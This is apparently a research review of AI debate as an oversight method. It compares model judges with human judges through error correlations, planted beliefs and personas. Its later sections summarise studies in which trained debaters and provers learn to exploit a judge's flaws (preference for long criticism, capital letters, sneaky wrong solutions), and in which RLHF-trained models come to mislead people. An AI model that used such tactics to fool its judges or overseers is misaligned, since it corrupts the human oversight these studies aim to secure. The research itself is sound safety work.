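Carro and colleagues studied whether debate can correct a mistaken judge. About half of their human participants already held a false general belief, but the models mostly knew the facts, so the researchers planted a belief by stating it in the model's instructions. They used the true version in half the runs and the false version in the other half. For example, a model might be told to take the view that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, which would make a false statement about American policy the natural one to choose.

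With planted beliefs, Claude's average accuracy before the debate fell to 52%, much closer to the human figure, but the debate affected Claude quite differently from people. The next table compares people who really held the false general belief with Claude when the researchers had planted it.

| Judges with the false belief | Began wrong | Corrected after debate | Began right | Abandoned after debate |
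|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 36 | 13 (36%) | 9 | 2 (22%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 172 | 13 (8%) | 26 | 23 (88%) |

Debate moved people towards the truth but moved Claude towards its planted belief. Among other models given the false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% and lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%. A planted belief can therefore give a model a starting accuracy similar to people's without making the model respond to arguments as people do.

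The instructions may partly explain Claude's resistance to changing its answer. Under them, the model had to answer from the assigned perspective but also change its answer if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues point out that a model may treat these as conflicting instructions. Claude's resistance could then reflect how it resolves such conflicts rather than how it weighs evidence.

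Models also followed their planted beliefs more closely than people followed their real ones. Before the debate, people's answers about the specific statements matched their general beliefs 67% of the time, compared with 87% for models. Someone who doubts that supersonic airliners ever flew may still have heard about the American ban, so a model that follows its planted belief more strictly will make errors that this person would not.

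The researchers tried to strengthen the beliefs of three small open models in other ways, including adding a demographic profile and persona capping, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs to push it towards a character such as a scientist or somebody afraid of flying. With capping alone, the models' answers matched the intended belief 58% of the time, and with all the methods combined, they matched it 79% of the time. Debate did not significantly improve any of the three models under any method. A researcher could probably tune such a mixture to reach the human figure of 67%, but the model might still be wrong about different statements than people are.

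To compare errors, the researcher should also give the model the same belief as the person who read the same debate. If a model given the false belief is compared with a person who holds the true one, many of the model's errors will come from an instruction unrelated to that person.

### One debate per person

Each participant in Carro and colleagues' study judged a single debate, so one debate could not influence how they judged another. This also meant that each verdict required another participant. The main condition had 92 verdicts for 200 versions of the debates, so most debates would have had no human verdict, and very few would have had the two or more needed to estimate the human ceiling.

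Two other experiments, in which people judged a debate alone before discussing it with others, provide more verdicts. To simulate voting, Carro and colleagues pooled these verdicts with those from the main condition and formed 72 groups of three people who had seen the same debate. Those 216 verdicts would be enough for a first estimate of the human ceiling and of each model's φ. If people's errors on the same debate are only weakly correlated, the 95% interval for φ would extend about 0.15 on either side of the estimate.

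With GPT-5.2, however, φ can be at most about 0.38, so the data might distinguish no overlap from nearly complete overlap, but not much in between. The data and code are public, so calculating φ would not require a new experiment if the files record which debate each participant read.

### COVID-19 claims and models with human profiles

Rahman and colleagues recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The participants judged factual claims from a set of 121, such as the claim that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, and the judge could question them over three rounds.

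People's accuracy rose from 63% to 70% in 448 debates and fell from 61% to 60% in 448 consultancies. The 68 participants did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. Some of debate's 10-point advantage in final accuracy may therefore come from better or more practised judges.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o personas, each listing one participant's age, gender, education, politics and other details, and their answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. After debates, GPT-4o with a persona was right 78.5% of the time if the debaters also knew the persona and 77.3% if they did not. Without a persona, it was right 69.8% of the time, almost the same as the human rate of 70.1%.

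If a persona made the model judge like the person it describes, the model's accuracy should have stayed near 70%. Instead it moved away from the human figure, which is a warning sign for using the model as a stand-in for human judges. Rahman and colleagues see the higher accuracy as promising for supervision, which is a different purpose.

#### Estimating the shared errors

Rahman and colleagues also report how often the model and the person gave the same verdict on the same claim. With two possible answers, this rate and the two accuracies determine the number of shared errors:

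shared errors = (agreement − 1 + human error rate + model error rate) / 2

For GPT-4o without a persona, that is (0.679 − 1 + 0.299 + 0.302) / 2 = 0.14. Both judges were wrong on about 14% of the claims, compared with 9% if their errors had been independent. The next table gives our estimates for both versions. The ranges cover both kinds of persona, because the published agreement rate does not distinguish between them.

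| | GPT-4o without a persona | GPT-4o with a persona |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreement with people | 67.9% | 66.1% |
| Agreement expected from independent errors | 58% | 61% |
| φ | 0.24 | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| Human error when the model is right | 23% | 27% |

People were wrong on 30% of the claims overall. Their expected error rate is 23% on claims the plain model got right and 27% on claims the persona model got right. Adding personas seems to have roughly halved the correlation between the model's errors and those of the people the personas describe. The models' higher accuracy does not make this result inevitable, because the correlation (φ) could still have reached about 0.8.

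The estimates are rough. Even if all 448 debates were unrelated, each φ would be uncertain by about ±0.09, so the drop could be due to chance. The calculation also assumes that the published accuracies apply to the same cases as the agreement rates. Each judge's questions shaped the debate, so people and models probably read different arguments about the same claim, which would lower φ for both versions of the model.

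#### A person's errors or a group's beliefs

A persona that lists someone's opinions might reproduce only what people with those opinions have in common. That would explain few errors in these debates, because the two groups were almost equally accurate, with 71% of mainstream judges' verdicts correct and 69% of sceptics'. Most mistakes must have had causes that a list of opinions doesn't include, either because both groups shared them or because they were particular to one person, such as a misread sentence.

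The agreement rates are no evidence that the personas captured how sceptics judge. Adding a persona raised the model's agreement with mainstream judges from 65.5% to 67.2%, but lowered its agreement with sceptics from 70.4% to 64.8%. Agreement with sceptics should have risen if the personas had reproduced their reasoning.

A better test would compare each persona model's errors with those of two people who judged the same claim, the person the persona describes and someone else with similar beliefs. If the model's errors match both people's equally well, the persona reproduces at most the errors shared by people with those beliefs. The existing data average nearly four human verdicts per claim, so they may contain enough such pairs for a first attempt.

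#### Deference to a consultant

Personas did increase the models' agreement with people in consultancy, from 52.2% to 64.7%. People were right 60% of the time, so independent errors could not produce agreement above 60%, however accurate the model was. The persona models therefore shared some errors with people in consultancy.

But they may have done so simply by trusting the consultant. We calculate from the published counts that people sided with the consultant in 327 of the 448 sessions, or 73%. A program that always accepted the consultant's answer, without reading the argument, would therefore have matched more of the human verdicts than the persona models did. The correlation between its errors and people's would have been just under 0.5, twice as high as for GPT-4o in debates.

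A high φ in consultancy can thus come from a rule as crude as "believe the expert". To look for a closer resemblance between the judges, researchers should calculate φ separately for consultants who argue for the right answer and for those who argue for the wrong one. A program that always sides with the consultant is always right in the first group and always wrong in the second, so it can't produce any correlation within either group.

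### Ratings of single speeches

Sternlicht and colleagues used 631 opening speeches on contested topics, such as whether to ban anonymous posts. Expert human debaters gave 152 of them, and older computer systems produced the rest, sometimes by combining arguments that people had written. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how well it supported its side. The researchers asked 23 models to rate the same speeches.

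Some models agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another. The strongest models also ranked the sources of the speeches much as people did, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 between the average scores. But they tended to give lower scores than people did, mainly to speeches from machines. Qwen2.5-72B gave speeches by human experts an average of about 4, close to the human rating. It gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human rating.

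Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong models may exaggerate the gap between good and bad speeches. They also mention that averaging 15 people's ratings smooths out the extremes. This can explain why human scores vary less from speech to speech, but not why the models' average for a whole group of speeches is two points lower than the human average, because averaging the ratings for each speech does not change the group's mean.

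Harsh scoring matters less in a debate, where the judge only has to choose a side. A judge who takes two points off both speeches still picks the same winner. The verdict can change if a model judge penalises a feature that only one side has, such as stilted prose. In most of the debate experiments, the same model writes both sides, which reduces such differences but does not remove them.

The measure of agreement also affects which model appears closest to human judges. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher kappa with people than Llama 3.1 70B did, because its scores were spread more like theirs. But the 70B model ranked the speeches more as people did, and ranking is more relevant to choosing winners.

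None of this measures errors, since nobody can say what score a speech on a contested topic should have received. A researcher could instead correlate the judges' deviations from the average human rating, as Kim and colleagues did with job applicants. Each speech has 15 human raters, so repeating the calculation on two halves of the human panel would show how much of a judge's deviation is noise.

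### Training models to judge more like people

Researchers can train a model judge on the correct answers or on people's verdicts. Most work so far has used the correct answers, which makes the judge more accurate, but only training on people's verdicts rewards it for reproducing human mistakes.

Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected. The model became about as accurate as Claude 2.1 when it was trained on the correct answers, but its accuracy fell when it was trained on the human judges' written reasoning. They evaluated both versions by accuracy, which can't show whether the second version made more human-like errors or just became worse.

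They also tried showing the judge a few solved debates before each new one. Four examples improved GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by 6 points. Using only debates that people had misjudged worked equally well with up to four examples, but less well with more. Because the examples came with the correct answers, the model learned from them to avoid human errors. Labelling the same debates with the human verdicts would have been a step towards a model that could stand in for human judges.

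Researchers at New York University training models to debate fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as the judge because open models made too many mistakes and the standard GPT-4-Turbo gave poorly calibrated confidence. Better calibration makes the training signal more useful, but a better-calibrated judge can still err on different debates than human judges do.

Two other projects focus more directly on human judgment. Google DeepMind's safety researchers have said they are training model judges to be better proxies for human judges. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* aims to predict how people decide, starting from the view that both truth and presentation influence them.

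A model judge trained as a proxy for human judges needs a stricter test than agreement with them. A judge that never made a mistake would match 88% of the human verdicts in Khan and colleagues' debates without predicting any of the human errors. The test should use new debates, with stories and people not used in training, and report how many human errors the proxy predicted and how many correct human verdicts it wrongly predicted would be errors.

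The proxy should also give the probability that a person will choose each answer, not just a single verdict. If 30% of people misjudge a debate, a proxy that must pick one answer will probably pick the correct one, and its verdict won't show that some people were wrong. A proxy that gives the wrong answer a 30% probability describes the human judges correctly. Researchers can check these predictions by grouping debates with similar predicted error rates and comparing each group's predicted rate with the share of people who were wrong.

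## Checking whether robustness to optimised debaters carries over to people

Because training can make a rare misleading argument common, an error correlation (φ) measured on ordinary debates may not hold for optimised debaters.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a general definition of this problem, known as reward hacking. A proxy is a measurable substitute for a goal that correlates with the goal under some ordinary pattern of behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to worse results on the goal than the ordinary behaviour did. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic. The goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. The two go together in ordinary driving, but when the cars learned to maximise average speed, the correlation broke down and journeys took longer than before. The same thing happened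 in simulations of pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in training a language model on learned human preferences.

Under this definition, the proxy and the goal can diverge without limit in situations that ordinary behaviour rarely produces. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that training can still improve results on the goal if it penalises departures from ordinary behaviour, and penalises them more heavily when the correlation is weaker. For debate, this suggests that φ is a better guide to lightly trained debaters than to heavily trained ones.

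### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 ordinary debates include 20 with argument M, which misleads the model 90% of the time and people 10%. Another 20 contain argument H, which misleads people 90% of the time and the model 10%. Within each of these groups, the judges' errors are independent. In the other 960 debates, each judge is wrong 10% of the time and both are wrong 5% of the time. Training debaters against the model raises the share of debates with M from 2% to 60%, and training them against people does the same for H.

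| Debaters | Human errors | Model errors | Shared errors | φ | Human error when the model is right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 116 | 116 | 52 | 0.37 | 7% |
| Trained against the model | 116 | 580 | 75 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Trained against people | 580 | 116 | 75 | 0.05 | 57% |

When the debaters are untrained, the model looks like a fairly good stand-in for human judges. After the debaters are trained against people, the model makes no more errors than before, while people misjudge more than half of the debates. A sample of 200 debates between untrained debaters would have contained about four with argument H, too few for anyone to notice the danger.

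### Two directions of transfer

Researchers can show people debates that fool the model, or show the model debates that fool people.

| Debates that fool | Shown to | What it means if they fool that judge too |
|---|---|---|
| The model | People | The model's failures warn about people |
| People | The model | The model's robustness reassures about people |

Researchers usually want to claim that if a debate doesn't fool the model, it won't fool people either. This robustness claim is logically the same as saying that whatever fools people also fools the model, so only the second row tests it. Even if people fell for every debate that fooled the model, they might also fall for others that the model judged correctly. If they saw through every debate that fooled the model, its failures would be false alarms, but its robustness could still carry over to people.

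Testing whether robustness to optimised debaters carries over to people requires searching for debates that mislead human judges. People's errors on ordinary debates are a poor substitute, because many come from inattention or weak arguments by the honest debater. Planted manipulations can test weaknesses that researchers already suspect, but a search may also find new ones. The most direct search trains a debater on human verdicts. Another approach needs fewer human verdicts because it trains the debater on a model that predicts them, then checks the resulting debates with real people. However, it will tend to miss any human weakness that the predictor has not learned.

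A good result applies only to the weaknesses that the search found. For example, a search guided by 500 human verdicts may miss weaknesses that a developer would find by training debaters on 50,000. Researchers should report how many verdicts the search used and how far it raised the human error rate.

### The test

The test compares matched debates before and after training:

1. Set aside questions with known answers that play no part in the training.
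2. Train one set of debaters against the model and another against people, and save copies at several levels of training.
3. Have the untrained debaters and each saved copy debate every question, with the same two answers, speaking order and length limits.
4. Collect new verdicts from the model and from people. Each person should see a question only once, with the levels of training in random order and unlabelled.
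5. At each level, calculate both error rates, each judge's error rate when the other is right and when it is wrong, and φ with its maximum. Plot all of them against the amount of training.

The new verdicts must come from people who did not guide the search. If people sometimes misjudge a debate through inattention alone, a set of debates chosen because one person got them wrong will include many that the next person gets right.

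The test measures how far the human error rate rises above its untrained level on debates trained against the model, and how far the model's error rate rises on debates trained against people. If human errors rise and the model's do not, the model's robustness does not carry over to people. If neither rises, people may be robust or the search may have been too weak, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

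φ needs care here because training usually raises one judge's error rate more than the other's, which lowers the maximum φ. In the invented example, φ could not exceed 0.31 after training. The share of human errors that the model also makes is easier to read. It falls from 44% on untrained debates to 13% on debates trained against people. Researchers should also measure the human ceiling at each level, since one trained argument may mislead nearly everyone and another only some people.

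Which debater is trained also matters. Training only the dishonest debater is a harsh test of the judge. A judge who fails it could still pass when both debaters are trained, because the honest debater may learn to expose the misleading argument. Training both therefore tests the whole protocol.

The test uses seven sets of debates, one from untrained debaters and three from debaters trained to different levels against each of the two judges. With 200 questions per set and two people judging each debate, it needs 2,800 human verdicts, which would cost $12,600 at Liu and colleagues' base pay rate. The 95% interval for a rise in human error from 20% to 40% would then be roughly 7 points either way. The search against people would need further verdicts.

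### Debate training against a model judge

In their August 2026 study of debate training, Kenton and colleagues optimised debaters against a fixed model judge and measured how robust the judge was. One debater, Alice, solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and the other, Bob, criticises her solution. The judge then gives eight verdicts on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob receives the rest. In the baseline, Alice has no opponent.

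A single model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both debaters. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about 66% of the problems alone. Alice's accuracy starts slightly below that but soon passes it. The reward uses the correct answers only in a third version, which shows how much training could achieve with perfect judging.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
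|---|---:|
| Judge, no opponent | 72.6% |
| Judge, with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. The gain at the peak is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated 99.9% probability that debate is better is overconfident, because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The difference later in training matters more. Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, but without an opponent it fell while her reward kept rising.

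The researchers tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which has the same formula as φ but compares the judge's verdicts with the truth rather than one judge's errors with another's. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer with debate. The judge became easier to fool when the researchers removed its hidden reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. Letting Alice answer Bob's criticism partly offset this.

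In the baseline, one successful manipulative habit spread quickly, appearing in about 90% of Alice's solutions after 30% of the training and in nearly all of them after 60%. Another experiment, with a fifth of the training problems, suggested that learning to convince the judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may make the same exploitable mistakes on many problems.

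Debate did not remove the pressure to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long criticism. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. The paper cites concurrent work by Wells and others, in which debate training made solutions more accurate but also taught the critic to exploit the judge.

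The study had no human judges, so it did not test transfer in either direction. Kenton and colleagues also caution that their judge and debaters have similar architectures and training data, whereas people overseeing a superhuman AI might fail in qualitatively different ways. For example, the word limits suit a judge that overvalues length, and people might need a different restriction. Some of Bob's tactics, such as writing in capital letters, might also work less well on people than on this judge.

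In a blog post about the study, Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. If they are right, optimising against people would find their flaws too, and debate might or might not protect them as well as it protected this model. To test whether the judge's failures predict human ones, researchers could show people matched solutions and debates from several stages of the training. The problems are hard, so participants would need enough mathematical skill and time to follow the arguments.

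### When a critic helps a weaker judge

A judge may resist bad arguments because it checks what the debaters claim. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when this happens, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposes an answer and defends it. In the debate condition, a second copy of the model reads the answer, decides whether it agrees, and argues for its view. The consultancy condition has no critic, and the proposer defends its own answer rather than one the researchers assigned.

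The next table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) |
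| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. In the three successful pairs, debate helped mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers, and nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first speech.

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when two conditions held: it was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairs where the critic did not help. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

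*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a case where this judge accepted a wrong answer even though the critic had correctly pointed out that the program failed when its input was zero. After reading the objection, the judge drew up a table of checks in which it credited the program with a special rule for zero that the code did not contain.

With only five pairs, the two conditions are a plausible explanation but not yet an established rule. It is also unclear whether people meet them. People who judge carefully might check an objection that a small model only summarises, but some of Michael and colleagues' judges missed clear arguments. A model that checks every objection could therefore resist arguments that mislead a tired or hurried person. Researchers could compare people and models by recording which objections each judge checked.

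The study also doesn't test the effects of training. A critic that helps before training may learn during it to make objections that sound convincing and are hard to check. The debaters and judge in every pair came from the same model family, so the caveat about Kenton and colleagues' judge applies here too.

### Solutions trained against a small model and judged by people

The most direct evidence on transfer comes from Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to primary-school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, to score how convincing each solution was. The prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier in one role, and for incorrect ones that did so in a second, "sneaky" role. After each round, they trained a new verifier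 on a mixture that included the latest solutions.

People then judged solutions under time pressure. In the main study, 75 participants made 15,983 judgements, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution. When the prover trained only to get correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to judge. When it trained to be both correct and convincing to the verifier, people judged its solutions more accurately in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as they had been before training, and it solved substantially more problems.

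That result shows that a benefit can carry over from a small model to people. The main study did not use the sneaky role, so it doesn't show whether people resist deliberate deception. Kirchner and colleagues tested sneaky solutions in an earlier pilot with ten people and a one-minute limit. People caught a fairly high share of them, but the share fell in later rounds. This suggests that the model's failures can help predict human ones.

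Kirchner and colleagues point out a serious flaw in the pilot. Participants judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have changed their accuracy. Fatigue would lower accuracy just as more deceptive solutions would, and practice would offset part of a real decline. The main study avoided this problem by assigning solutions at random and limiting each person to four hours.

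The rounds also differ from training longer against one judge, because later sneaky solutions had to fool a more robust verifier. Early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones contained subtler flaws. A weak judge may therefore fail on arguments that people would easily reject, and its failures may become more informative about people as it improves.

In another version of the same pilot, the prover earned reward only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct. Over the rounds, the verifier generally became harder to fool, but human accuracy did not change significantly. This version had ten participants and the same flawed design, so it is weak evidence that people gained nothing. It is still a reason not to assume that human judgment improves when a model judge becomes more robust.

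No opponent argued against the solutions, so the setting resembles consultancy more than debate. The prover trained to make its solutions easy to check also solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, address this by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. A researcher would still need human verdicts to find out whether solutions rewritten for a model are also easier for people to check.

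### Training against an imitation of human judgment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, came closer to searching against people. They trained models on automatic rewards meant to imitate human judgment, then had people check the outputs. For questions about long stories, they used one reward model trained on human verdicts collected by Khan and colleagues, and another trained on general human preferences. For programming, the reward was a simple automatic check based on how people had tested programs in a pilot.

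People accepted far more wrong programs after the model's training, even though the programming check had seemed a good stand-in for human judges. The check's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people. The next table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
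|---|---:|---:|
| Stories, learned from verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, learned from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, automatic check | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, those models misled people far less often when they were wrong, so training alone does not explain the increase.

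*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems in the training. In the story task, the reward models never saw the story, and the model in training saw so little of it that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model could therefore learn to give convincing answers, but seldom correct ones. Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on general preferences with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They also found shortened inputs in the programming task, but they did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study.

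The criticism greatly weakens the evidence that standard training makes models misleading. It matters less for whether results transfer to people, because people did misjudge the outputs, even if the training was unrealistic. The study therefore shows that optimising against an imitation of human judgment can produce answers that mislead real people, which supports using such an imitation to search for weaknesses in human judgment.

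None of these studies showed a separate model judge arguments that had been optimised against people. As a first attempt, a researcher could give several current models the outputs from Wen and colleagues, with the same information that people had, and see whether they also accept more wrong answers from the model after its training than before. Some of these models may be able to solve the problems themselves and reject every wrong answer. Their robustness would then not be evidence about people, who accepted nearly half of the wrong programs. To test debate itself, the researcher could add an opponent to each output and have both kinds of judge decide again.
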